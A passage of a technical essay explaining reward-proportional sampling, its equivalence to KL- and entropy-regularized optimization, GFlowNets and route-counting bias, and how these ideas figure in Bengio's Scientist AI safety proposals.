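# Sampling in proportion to reward and its equivalence to entropy-regularized optimization

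## What does it mean to sample in proportion to reward, and why would anyone do it?

Sampling in proportion to reward means choosing among scored options at random, with each option's probability proportional to its score. An option with twice the score is chosen twice as often, but the highest-scoring option is not always chosen. Machine learning researchers use this rule to propose new molecules and to carry out Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs about hypotheses using data. Some have also argued that AI systems that sample or estimate probabilities in this way would be safer than systems that maximize a reward.

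An option can be anything the system might put out: a molecule, a sentence, a plan, a scientific theory. Each option x has a reward R(x), a positive number. A policy is a rule that gives each available option, or each available next step, a probability. Suppose there are three options with rewards 1, 2 and 7. A maximizer takes the third every time. A proportional sampler adds the rewards, gets 10, and divides each reward by that sum, so its policy gives the options probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The sum is the normalizing constant, Z, and the general rule is

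π(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of R over all options.

Z takes a second to compute for three options, but nobody can compute it by listing every molecule that a chemist could in principle build. This is why sampling in proportion to a known reward can be hard.

The rewards in this rule are weights, so only their ratios matter. Doubling all three leaves the probabilities unchanged because Z doubles too. Adding 10 to each doesn't change the maximizer's choice, but it changes the sampler's probabilities to 0.275, 0.3 and 0.425. The number of options also matters. If one option has reward 7 and a thousand others have reward 1, the sampler picks the best one in less than 1% of its draws.

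The temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favors high rewards. The sampler raises each reward to the power 1/T before normalizing, so at T = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the rewards themselves. At T = 0.5, rewards of 1, 2 and 7 become weights of 1, 4 and 49, and the third option gets about 91% of the probability. At T = 2 it gets about 52%. As T approaches zero, the sampler almost always picks the option with the highest reward, and as T grows, the probabilities become nearly equal.

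Often the system also has a base distribution μ, a reference policy that it is penalized for departing from. This might be the uniform distribution or the behaviour of an existing model. The policy that combines μ with the reward has probabilities proportional to μ(x) exp(r(x)/T), where r(x) = ln R(x) is the log-reward. It is called a Boltzmann policy, after the distribution of the same form in statistical mechanics. If the base distribution in the example is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at T = 1 the weights are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and the third option comes up only 37% of the time, even though it has the highest reward.

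Authors differ over whether they call R(x) or its logarithm, r(x), the reward. Ahn's tutorial, *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers*, uses the word for r(x). Its sampler draws molecules in proportion to the exponential of the reward, so a molecule with a reward of 4 appears about 7.4 times as often as one with a reward of 2. If 4 and 2 were values of R(x), the ratio would be 2.

Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(x) ln π(x), measures how spread out a policy is. It is largest for the uniform distribution and zero for a policy that always picks the same option. For the three options, the uniform policy has an entropy of 1.10 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the proportional sampler 0.80, and the maximizer 0. The KL divergence, KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/μ(x)), measures how far a policy departs from a base distribution μ. The density ratio, π(x)/μ(x), is how many times as likely an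 option is under the policy as under the base distribution. With a uniform base, the third option's density ratio is 2.1 for the sampler and 3 for the maximizer, and their KL divergences are 0.30 and 1.10 nats. When the base is uniform, the KL divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing KL divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

### Molecules and theories

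The sampler gets a lower average reward than the maximizer, 5.4 compared with 7 in the example. Someone who trusted the rewards completely and wanted a single option would have no use for the sampler.

In drug discovery, people do not fully trust the rewards and want more than one option. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that learns to build objects step by step so that finished objects appear in proportion to their reward. (The first author is Emmanuel Bengio. Yoshua Bengio, whose safety proposals come up below, is a co-author.) The paper's motivating case is a laboratory that can test a large batch of candidate drugs at once but can run only a few rounds. Between rounds, the researchers train a fast model on the results so far and generate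 the next batch using its predictions as the reward. They then test that batch and retrain the model.

The reward in this loop is a proxy, usually for another proxy. The fast model might predict the result of a docking simulation, which estimates how well a small molecule binds to a target protein. The simulation stands in for tests on cells or mice, and those stand in for clinical trials. A policy that maximizes expected reward generates only the molecule with the highest prediction, and Bengio and colleagues report that in practice ordinary reinforcement learning often settled on one or very few good molecules.

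Suppose, in the small example, that the 7 is a mistake: the third molecule looks excellent in simulation but does nothing in a cell. A maximizer fills a batch of ten with it. Ten independent draws from the proportional sampler have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the other two molecules. A chemist could instead order the ten highest-scoring different molecules, but high scorers are often near-copies of one another, and then they are likely to share whatever feature caused the error. There are other ways to get variety, such as batch Bayesian optimization, which the 2021 paper mentions. The paper claims an advantage over methods that compare candidates in pairs, because its computation grows in proportion to the batch size, while theirs grows at least with the square of the batch size. The difference is large for batches of a hundred thousand, which synthetic biology may allow.

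The protection comes from sampling a variety of molecules and then testing them in the laboratory to identify the bad ones. If we drew only one molecule and acted on it without testing, we would pick the faulty one 70% of the time.

By 2021, there was already a standard tool for sampling from unnormalized weights, Markov chain Monte Carlo. This is a family of methods that start from one option and repeatedly change it, mostly in local steps. When the high-reward regions are small and far apart, these methods can take extremely long to get from one to the next. GFlowNets are designed to do this searching during training and then generate each candidate from scratch, but Malek, Laajil and colleagues report that trained GFlowNets often get stuck on the regions they found early.

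The other reason to want such a sampler comes from statistics. In Bayesian inference, a theory has a prior probability, which is its plausibility before the data, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The product of the two is the theory's weight, and its posterior probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all theories. This is R(x)/Z again, with the weight as the reward, so a sampler that draws theories in proportion to this reward samples exactly from the posterior. "Reward" is an odd word here, because the number measures how well the evidence supports a theory, not how desirable it would be for the theory to be true.

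### The safety motive

The proposals that connect such samplers to AI safety come mostly from Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, and they start from the Bayesian use. In the blog post *AI Scientists*, Bengio points out that many theories usually fit a given dataset, that only one is correct, and that they can disagree about what a particular action will do. Current training combines maximum likelihood (fitting the data as closely as possible) with reinforcement learning, and he argues that the resulting network may rely implicitly on a single theory. He would instead train a generative model to sample one theory at a time from an approximation of the posterior. A second network, trained only by the first, would learn to answer questions by averaging over the theories. One could then use it to estimate the probability that a proposed action causes major harm, and reject the action if that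 probability exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people.

Suppose the weights 1, 2 and 7 belong to three theories, and only the second predicts that an action would be disastrous. A system that uses only the best-supported theory finds no danger. Averaging the three predictions by weight gives a 20% chance of disaster, which is enough for any sensible threshold to stop the action. As with the molecules, a single draw doesn't provide this protection. A system that sampled one theory and acted on it would treat the action as harmless four times out of five.

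Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, turned this into a research plan for a system they call Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, with an inference machine, which takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability. The prior favours short theories, falling exponentially with description length. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits shorter than an equally accurate rival gets about a thousand times its weight. They suggest GFlowNet training as one way to approximate the posterior, but concede that researchers have so far tried such methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of frontier AI.

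Bengio and colleagues claim that the main benefit of the Bayesian part is avoiding overconfidence. Ordinary objectives do not distinguish between a learner that spreads its belief over all the good explanations and one that commits to a single explanation, while the Bayesian objective favors covering them all. This would matter for interpreting instructions as much as for physics. If a safety specification has several plausible readings and an action is dangerous under some of them, the system can reject the action without first deciding which reading is right. They compare the difference between maximum likelihood and the Bayesian approach to the difference between reward maximization and "reward matching" with maximum-entropy regularization, which groups matching the reward with adding an entropy term. Reward maximization can settle on any locally optimal policy, while reward matching looks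 for all the ways in which the reward can be high.

They also claim that a Scientist AI would not be an agent. They say dangerous agency needs affordances (ways to act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, and they would limit the affordances and eliminate the goal-directedness. The training objective has a unique best solution, the correct conditional probability for every query, so a system at that optimum cannot slant an answer to influence events. This claim depends on what the system outputs and on the uniqueness of the right answer, and I doubt that proportional sampling itself contributes much to it. Bengio's own post supports this. He calls the question-answering network the "AI Agent" because anyone can ask it how to achieve a goal, feed it observations, and carry out its answers.

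Since then the argument has focused more on the training signal. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio leads the research, published a formal version in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that learns to approximate the posterior over statements in natural language. Sampling keeps a supporting role. A component called the Explainer proposes sets of relevant unobserved statements, and the system can average the Predictor's answers over them. The safety case depends on a requirement that training never reward, penalize or select a Predictor for the downstream consequences of its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the underlying principle as separating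 understanding from preferences about how the world unfolds.

The main theorem proves that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training loss, under the distribution from which training starts. The second is the factor by which training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue only informally that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training signal favours them. Separate code determines what is released. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, a further query returns a 30% risk of harm from releasing that number, and the code withholds the answer.

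The formula R(x)/Z does not enforce the 2026 requirement, which forbids training that rewards predicted consequences. R(x) can be the support that data give to a theory or the money that a plan is likely to make. With the second kind of reward, the sampler still samples in proportion to R(x), but its training violates the requirement. So the safety case for posterior estimation does not automatically apply to a system that samples its actions in proportion to how good their results look.

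For such a system, the hope is instead to limit the effects of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The 2025 paper illustrates this with an apocryphal factory that had to meet a quota for the number of nails it made, so it made masses of tiny, useless ones. Optimizing a proxy improves the real objective at first, but past some point makes it worse. A mild optimizer is a system designed to improve on some base behaviour without pushing its objective to the extreme. It is meant to get the early gains from a proxy reward and stop before further optimization harms the real objective.

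A proportional sampler chooses each option x with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the option's reward and Z is the total reward over all options. It therefore leaves some probability on every option with positive reward, instead of always choosing the one with the highest reward. But this policy also exactly maximizes another quantity, the average log-reward plus the entropy, so replacing "maximize" with "sample in proportion" doesn't by itself show that the sampler is a different kind of system.

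## Why is a proportional sampler also the optimum of a regularized objective?

Consider a policy π that makes a single choice from a finite list of options. A regularized objective scores the policy by its average log-reward minus a penalty for leaving the base distribution:

J(π) = E_π[r] − T · KL(π‖μ).

Here E_π[r] is the sum of π(x) r(x) over all options. A policy gains by shifting probability towards options with high rewards, and it pays T for each nat of KL divergence from μ. The highest possible score is T ln Z, and only the Boltzmann policy reaches it:

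π*(x) = μ(x) exp(r(x)/T) / Z, where Z is the sum of μ(x) exp(r(x)/T) over all options.

The proof needs some algebra and no calculus. (Leave out any option with μ(x) = 0, since a policy that might pick it pays an infinite penalty.) Take the logarithm of the formula for π* and solve for r(x):

r(x) = T ln π*(x) − T ln μ(x) + T ln Z.

Now put this into the score. The KL penalty contributes −T ln π(x) + T ln μ(x) for each option, so

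J(π) = Σ π(x) [T ln π*(x) − T ln μ(x) + T ln Z − T ln π(x) + T ln μ(x)].

The two terms in μ cancel. The term T ln Z is the same for every option, and the probabilities π(x) add up to one, so it comes out of the sum unchanged. This leaves

J(π) = T ln Z − T · KL(π‖π*).

Every policy therefore falls short of T ln Z by exactly T times its KL divergence from the Boltzmann policy. It remains to show that a KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = π*(x)/π(x) and average over the options that π can pick:

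−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(x) ln(π*(x)/π(x)) ≤ Σ π*(x) − Σ π(x) ≤ 0.

Equality requires π(x) = π*(x) for every option, so π* is the only policy with no shortfall.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same optimum by using a Lagrange multiplier to find the point where the derivatives are zero, then arguing from concavity that this point is the unique maximum. The algebraic proof also gives the score of every policy that isn't optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this to show that, within any restricted set of policies, the one with the highest score is still the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*. This is useful because a neural network can represent only some policies, and π* may not be among them.

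With infinitely many options, Z can be infinite, and then no Boltzmann policy exists. For example, if option n has reward 1/n, the rewards have an infinite sum, so it is impossible to sample in proportion to them. The general theorem, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, therefore requires Z to be finite, as stated in *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026). The paper adds that π* attains the maximum if the average absolute value of r(x)/T under π* is also finite.

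### The rewards 1, 2 and 7 again

To get the proportional sampler, make μ uniform over N options, set T = 1 and let r(x) = ln R(x). Then exp(r(x)) is just R(x), the factor 1/N cancels, and π*(x) is R(x) divided by the sum of the rewards. With a uniform base the KL penalty amounts to an entropy bonus, apart from a constant, so the objective becomes

E_π[ln R] + H(π),

whose maximum is the logarithm of the total reward. For rewards of 1, 2 and 7, that is ln 10.

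| Policy | Average log-reward | Entropy | Score | KL divergence from the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampler | 1.5008 | 0.8018 | 2.3026 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.8797 | 1.0986 | 1.9783 | 0.3243 |
| Maximizer | 1.9459 | 0 | 1.9459 | 0.3567 |

Subtracting the uniform policy's score or the maximizer's score from 2.3026 gives that policy's value in the last column, as the proof requires. The maximizer, which always takes the best option, scores lowest on this objective, slightly below the uniform policy, which ignores the rewards.

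The proportional sampler maximizes the average of ln R plus entropy, rather than the average of R plus entropy. If we used R instead of ln R for rewards of 1, 2 and 7, the optimal weights would be e, e² and e⁷, and the policy would pick the third option 99.1% of the time. The logarithm makes equal ratios count equally, so ln R rises by the same amount when the reward goes from 1 to 2 as when it goes from 3.5 to 7. ln R also falls without limit as R approaches zero, which is why a proportional sampler never picks an option with zero reward.

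The proof also shows how much a small error lowers the score. Suppose a system estimates the top reward as 8 when it is 7, and samples in proportion to its estimates. It picks the third option 72.7% of the time instead of 70%, and its score drops by only 0.002, because near the optimum the shortfall grows with the square of the error. A maximizer with a wrong estimate loses nothing if it still picks the right option, but otherwise it loses the whole difference in reward. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes how this affects learning in multi-step problems where the learner can query a simulator. Without regularization, the number of samples needed to reduce the shortfall to ε grows like 1/ε². With a KL penalty, it grows only like 1/ε once ε is smaller than the temperature, if we ignore logarithmic factors.

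### Temperature

The exponent 1/T on the rewards follows from the formula for π*, because exp(r(x)/T) equals R(x) to the power 1/T when r(x) = ln R(x). Information theorists apply the same construction to a probability distribution p and call the result, which is proportional to a power of p, the escort distribution. *Information on trajectories* (2026) obtains it as the optimum of a similar trade-off between divergence and entropy.

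The policy depends only on the ratio r(x)/T. Squaring every reward R(x) therefore has the same effect as halving the temperature, so T = 1 has no special status unless the scale of R is meaningful in itself, as it is when R(x) is a probability.

To find the limits, compare an option x with the best option, b:

π*(x)/π*(b) = (μ(x)/μ(b)) · exp(−(r(b) − r(x))/T).

As T approaches zero, the exponential goes to zero for every option whose reward is below the top. If μ is uniform, the odds of an option with reward 2 against one with reward 7 are 2 to 7 at T = 1 and about 4 to a million at T = 0.1. Options that tie for the top reward have an exponential of 1 at every T, so they keep their relative probabilities under μ. As T grows, the exponential approaches 1 for every option and the policy approaches μ.

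The maximum score, T ln Z, is close to the average log-reward under μ at very high temperatures and close to the highest log-reward when the temperature is near zero. In the three-option example, it rises from 0.880 to 1.946 as the temperature falls.

A proportional sampler can still pick the best option only rarely if there are many mediocre ones. Suppose one option has reward 100 and a million others have reward 1. The sampler picks the good option only about once in 10,000 draws, since its weight is 100 and the others' weights total a million. Always picking the good option gives a log-reward of ln 100 = 4.6 and no entropy. Choosing evenly among the other million gives no log-reward but an entropy of ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, so it scores higher on the objective.

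Cubing the rewards, which means setting T = 1/3, triples the log-reward of the good option to 13.8. This matches the entropy of the million mediocre options, so the sampler picks the good option half the time. Squared rewards would give it 1% of the draws, and rewards to the fourth power 99%. So a modest change in temperature takes this policy from almost never choosing the best option to almost always choosing it. The temperature at which this happens depends on the number of mediocre options. With a billion instead of a million, cubed rewards would give the good option only 0.1% of the draws. How strongly a sampler optimizes therefore depends on how many options there are at each level of reward, as well as on T.

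The formula and the word "temperature" both come from physics. Gibbs introduced the distribution in *Elementary Principles of Statistical Mechanics* (1902). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Gibbs distribution* writes its weights as exp(−H/θ), where H is the energy of a state and θ corresponds to T. Low energy corresponds to high log-reward. Physicists minimize free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives the result about shortfalls in that form, showing that a trial distribution's free energy exceeds the minimum by T times its KL divergence from Gibbs's distribution. In 1957 E. T. Jaynes derived the same distribution as the one with the greatest entropy for a given average energy. Control theorists arrived at the formula in the 2000s. Kappen, in *Path integrals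 and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, showed that a change of variables makes a nonlinear equation linear for a class of noisy control problems, and *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* traces the logarithmic transformation back to Schrödinger. Todorov introduced a related class of problems in 2007, and Todorov (2009) penalizes control by the KL divergence between how a system moves with control and how it moves without it. Brian Ziebart derived the version with a uniform base for reinforcement learning in 2010, and Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues applied it to deep networks in 2018 with the soft actor-critic algorithm. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, recounts much of this history and adds that researchers who fine-tune language models later rediscovered the results largely independently.

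### Bayesian inference as a special case

A Bayesian posterior is the Boltzmann policy at T = 1, with the prior as μ and the logarithm of the likelihood as r(x). Z is then the overall probability of the data, which statisticians call the evidence. For any distribution q over the hypotheses, the objective becomes

J(q) = E_q[ln p(data | x)] − KL(q‖prior) = ln p(data) − KL(q‖posterior).

Statisticians call J(q) the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it can't exceed ln p(data). Variational inference uses it to approximate posteriors that are too hard to compute exactly. It searches a manageable family of distributions for the member with the highest ELBO. By the equation above, that member is also the closest to the posterior in KL divergence, and finding it doesn't require knowing Z.

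Suppose three theories have prior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and give the observed data probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The evidence is 0.19 and the posterior is 0.316, 0.316 and 0.368. Putting all the probability on the third theory, the most probable given the data, yields an ELBO of ln 0.07 = −2.66. This is about one nat below the maximum of ln 0.19 = −1.66, because the third theory's posterior probability is only 37%.

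Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) apply this to language models in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fine-tune a pretrained model to score well on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They usually add a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained model. Korbak and colleagues treat the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/T) as the likelihood.

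A likelihood has to be the probability of some event, so at T = 1 Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O for optimality and set the probability that O is true, given a text x, to exp(r(x)). They assume that r(x) is never positive, since otherwise exp(r(x)) could exceed 1. In their example, r(x) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. The optimal policy is then the pretrained model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

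Korbak and colleagues use the inference view to explain why the KL penalty is there. If training maximizes expected reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfectly accurate reward. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that reward maximization without a divergence term makes models degenerate, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes a KL divergence in the opposite direction and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. They conclude that the success comes from matching a target distribution, and that "reinforcement learning" is just another way to describe this.

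This argument works best for tasks where people want variety, such as writing stories. If a task has one right answer, or if an agent has to choose its next action, developers may want a policy that always picks the best option. Developers who do want variety could also reward it directly. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one of the two descriptions, because J(π) and −T · KL(π‖π*) differ only by a constant and so have the same maximizer.

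The paper also makes a more practical contribution by separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation. If a fine-tuned model produces bad text, either the reward and prior define a bad target or training has failed to reach a good one, and the two failures need different remedies. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account leaves some results unexplained. For example, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula for π* partly explains this. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the pretrained model, the exact optimum at every temperature gains σ√(2·KL) in expected reward, but this doesn't explain why the intermediate stages of training follow the same curve.

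### How literal is the posterior?

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, asks when the optimum of a KL-regularized objective is literally a posterior, within a single probability model that also contains the signal prompting the update. In general, Ortega says, such an update only resembles one. When it is literally a posterior, the shift from prior to posterior determines the differences in reward between options but not their absolute level. (In multi-step problems, these differences include the value of what comes later.)

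Scaling the probability that O is true by a constant changes only the posterior after learning that O is false. Take rewards of 1, 2 and 7 with a uniform prior, and suppose O is true with probability R(x)/7, which is 1/7, 2/7 and 1 for the three options. Learning that O is true gives the proportional sampler's probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, while learning that O is false gives 6/11, 5/11 and 0. If we use R(x)/70 instead, the first posterior stays the same, but the second becomes almost uniform, with probabilities of 0.345, 0.34 and 0.315.

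With a real observation, such as a medical test, the probabilities of a negative result are facts about the test. Here they depend on an arbitrary constant, which KL-penalized training doesn't need to specify because it always conditions on O being true. Any reward with an upper limit can be turned into a likelihood this way, including a plan's expected profit. The optimum is therefore mathematically a posterior, but the reward may not be evidence about the world.

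The Bayesian reading is more natural when the reward is a yes-or-no test. In the paper on binary rewards, Dymetman considers language models trained with a verifier that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. A model that repeats one correct answer and a model that gives many different correct answers both have an expected reward of 1. With a KL penalty, the optimum as T approaches zero is the pretrained model conditioned on the answer being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Among all policies that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the pretrained model.

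But a network that cannot represent the filtered model may learn a quite different distribution as the temperature T falls. In Dymetman's toy example there are five answers. The base model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate policy spreads its correct answers in exactly the filtered proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on one correct answer and is wrong only 2% of the time. The second policy scores higher whenever T is below about 0.064, because its extra accuracy then outweighs its larger KL penalty, even though it has lost most of the filtered model's variety.

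Minimizing KL(π‖filtered model) directly does not fix this either, because that divergence is infinite for any policy that gives an incorrect answer nonzero probability, and language models normally give every string some probability. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(filtered model‖π), does not have this problem, and Dymetman suggests training on it instead.

Fan cautions that many commonly used algorithms optimize surrogates for the KL-regularized objective, so we can know the exact optimum without knowing whether a trained model has reached it.

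The prior and the reward together define the target, so one can also try to sample from it without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on language models that are available only through a paid interface. The method runs several copies of the agent in parallel and trains a separate, smaller network to predict how much more reward each run will collect. At intervals, it discards runs with low weights and duplicates runs with high ones. If the predictions were exact, a weighted draw from the finished runs would approach a draw from π* as the number of copies grew. The method did better than prompting alone in three simulated environments: online shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting. With enough computation at run time, it also beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to a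 model's parameters. When only one result is needed, the method can keep the run with the highest total reward instead of drawing one by weight, which makes it an approximate maximizer rather than an approximate sampler.

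## Does the equivalence survive when the option is built step by step?

The equivalence survives, but only with a correction to the reward. The proof in the previous section treats a policy as a single choice from a list of options. In practice, a system builds a molecule fragment by fragment, so its policy chooses one step at a time. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds an entropy bonus at every step. Without the correction, this favours objects that can be built in many ways, so the system does not sample objects in proportion to their rewards. The researchers who developed GFlowNets concluded in 2021 that their method and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning agree only in a special case. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) showed how to make them agree on any finite graph without cycles.

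A small graph shows both the problem and the solution. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) uses one that represents building small molecules. Building starts from an empty molecule, s0, and the first step leads to one of two partial molecules, s1 or s2. The next step leads from s1 to the finished molecule x3 or x4, and from s2 to x4 or x5. Two of these four routes (the papers call them trajectories) end at x4, because its fragments can be added in either order. Suppose all three finished molecules have a reward of 1. A proportional sampler should then produce each a third of the time.

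### Flow through partial objects

Yoshua Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, compare a GFlowNet to a stream of particles, each moving through the graph from the empty object to a finished one. The flow along a step, F(s→s'), is the number of particles that take that step, and the flow through a state, F(s), is the number that pass through it.

The flow has to meet two conditions. At every partial object, as much flow leaves as arrives. At every finished object x, the flow that arrives equals the reward, R(x). In the example, each finished molecule receives one unit, so three units have to leave s0. In general, the flow out of s0 is Z, the sum of all the rewards.

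Any flow that meets these conditions gives a policy, which GFlowNet researchers call the forward policy. At state s, it takes the step to s' with probability

P_F(s'|s) = F(s→s') / F(s).

This policy reaches each state s with probability F(s)/Z, which can be proved by induction. The claim is true at s0, where the flow is Z and the probability is 1. If it is true for every predecessor s of a state s', then the policy goes through s and on to s' with probability F(s→s')/Z, and summing over the predecessors gives F(s')/Z. The flow at a finished object x is R(x), so the policy samples x with probability R(x)/Z, in proportion to its reward.

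Many flows meet the conditions. In the example, let u be the part of x4's unit of flow that arrives through s1. Then s1 carries a flow of 1 + u and s2 carries 2 − u. With u = 0.5, the policy moves to s1 or s2 with equal probability, and from either it goes on to x4 a third of the time. With u = 0.9, it moves to s1 63% of the time. From s1 it then goes on to x4 47% of the time, and from s2 9% of the time. Both policies produce x4 in exactly a third of all draws.

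What distinguishes these flows is the backward policy:

P_B(s|s') = F(s→s') / F(s').

The backward policy P_B gives the probability that a particle now at s' came from s. At x4 it gives s1 probability u and s2 probability 1 − u. Every other state has just one predecessor, whose backward probability is 1. Bengio and colleagues prove that the rewards and a backward policy together completely determine the flow. One can compute it by starting from the finished objects, splitting each object's reward among its predecessors according to P_B, and working back to s0. A common choice is the uniform backward policy, which splits the flow equally among the predecessors, so u = 0.5 in the example.

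On a large graph, a neural network has to learn the flow. Checking conservation directly requires a sum over all the steps into and out of a state. This can be expensive: in the molecule task that Tiapkin and colleagues use, there are about 10^16 states, each with between 100 and 2,000 possible next steps. Detailed balance avoids the sum by comparing two expressions for the flow along a single step:

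F(s) · P_F(s'|s) = F(s') · P_B(s|s').

If this equation holds for every step, conservation follows, because the probabilities in each policy add up to one. The name comes from a condition of the same form in Markov chain Monte Carlo.

If we multiply the equation along a whole route from s0 to x, the flows through the intermediate states cancel. This leaves trajectory balance:

Z · (product of P_F along the route) = R(x) · (product of P_B along the route).

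For the route through s1 to x4, with the uniform backward policy, the left side is 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 and the right side is 1 × 1/2 × 1, so both are one half. During training, the network generates routes and reduces the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. It can learn Z as one more parameter, so Z doesn't have to be computed in advance. If the two sides match on every route, their sums over all the routes to x also match. The left sum is Z times the probability of x, and the right sum is R(x), because the backward probabilities of those routes add up to one. So if trajectory balance holds exactly, the network samples each x in exact proportion to its reward.

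### How an entropy bonus comes to count routes

In reinforcement learning, each step from s to s' has a reward r(s,s'), on the same logarithmic scale as r(x). The value of a state, V(s), is the highest total that any policy can expect from s onward, adding up the rewards and T times the entropy of each choice along the way. Taking a particular step and continuing optimally is worth Q(s,s') = r(s,s') + V(s'). (All of this assumes that steps have no random outcomes.)

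The choice at s is then the single-choice problem that the previous section solved, with Q in place of the log-reward and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The solution is a Boltzmann policy, and the maximum is T times the logarithm of its normalizing constant:

V(s) = T ln Σ exp(Q(s,s')/T), summed over the possible next states s',

π(s'|s) = exp((Q(s,s') − V(s))/T).

These are the soft Bellman equations. They set V(s) to a log-sum-exp of the Q values, where the ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q. The log-sum-exp exceeds the largest Q by at most T ln N when there are N possible steps, and this excess disappears as T approaches zero.

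The bias arises because a state with N equally good next steps is worth T ln N more than a state with only one, whether those N steps lead to N different objects or eventually to the same one.

In the example with T = 1, suppose the only reward is ln R(x) at the end, which is zero for all three molecules. States s1 and s2 each have two next steps worth zero, so both have a value of ln 2, and V(s0) = ln(2 + 2) = ln 4. The policy chooses each next step with probability 1/2, so each of the four routes has probability 1/4. It therefore produces x3, x4 and x5 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, although their rewards are equal.

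In general, when π(s'|s) is multiplied along a route, the intermediate values cancel again, and the route's probability is exp((total reward along the route − V(s0))/T). Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning therefore samples routes exactly in proportion to exp(total reward/T). If T = 1 and only the finished object carries a reward, each route to x has a probability proportional to R(x). If n(x) routes lead to x, the total probability of x is proportional to n(x)R(x).

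The bonus rewards the entropy of the whole route, which is what the step entropies add up to on average. The route's entropy is the entropy of the finished object plus the average entropy of the route once we know the object. A chemist who wants varied molecules cares only about the object's entropy. The biased policy, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, has 1.040 nats of object entropy and 0.347 nats from the order of assembly. The exact sampler with u = 0.5 has 1.099 and 0.231. The biased policy therefore has 0.06 nats less variety in its molecules but 0.12 nats more in how it makes them.

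The factor of two becomes much larger in bigger problems. If a system can add a set's members in any order, it can build a set of five by 120 routes and a set of ten by 3,628,800. With equal rewards, the uncorrected policy would pick a particular set of ten about 30,000 times as often as a particular set of five. Bengio and colleagues warn that objects that take more steps usually have exponentially more routes, so the policy would rarely pick objects that take fewer steps.

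Objects of the same size can also differ in how many routes lead to them. In one test problem from Deleu and colleagues, the sampler builds evolutionary trees by repeatedly joining two smaller trees under a new common ancestor. With four species A, B, C and D, a tree that pairs A with B and C with D has two routes, since either pair can be joined first. A tree that joins A and B, then adds C, then D, has only one. There are 3 trees of the paired kind and 12 of the other kind. If all 15 had the same reward, a proportional sampler would produce a paired tree 20% of the time. The uncorrected policy would do so 33% of the time, because paired trees account for 6 of the 18 routes. A biologist who treated these frequencies as posterior probabilities would overestimate how strongly the data support paired trees.

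The bias does not arise when every object has exactly one route, so that the graph is a tree and n(x) is always 1. Writing a sequence from left to right is the usual example. The bias also vanishes if all objects have the same number of routes, because the common factor cancels when we normalize. Deleu and colleagues give the example of assigning values to n variables in any order, where every complete assignment has n! routes. They still recommend correcting the reward as a general practice.

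### The claim that only trees would do

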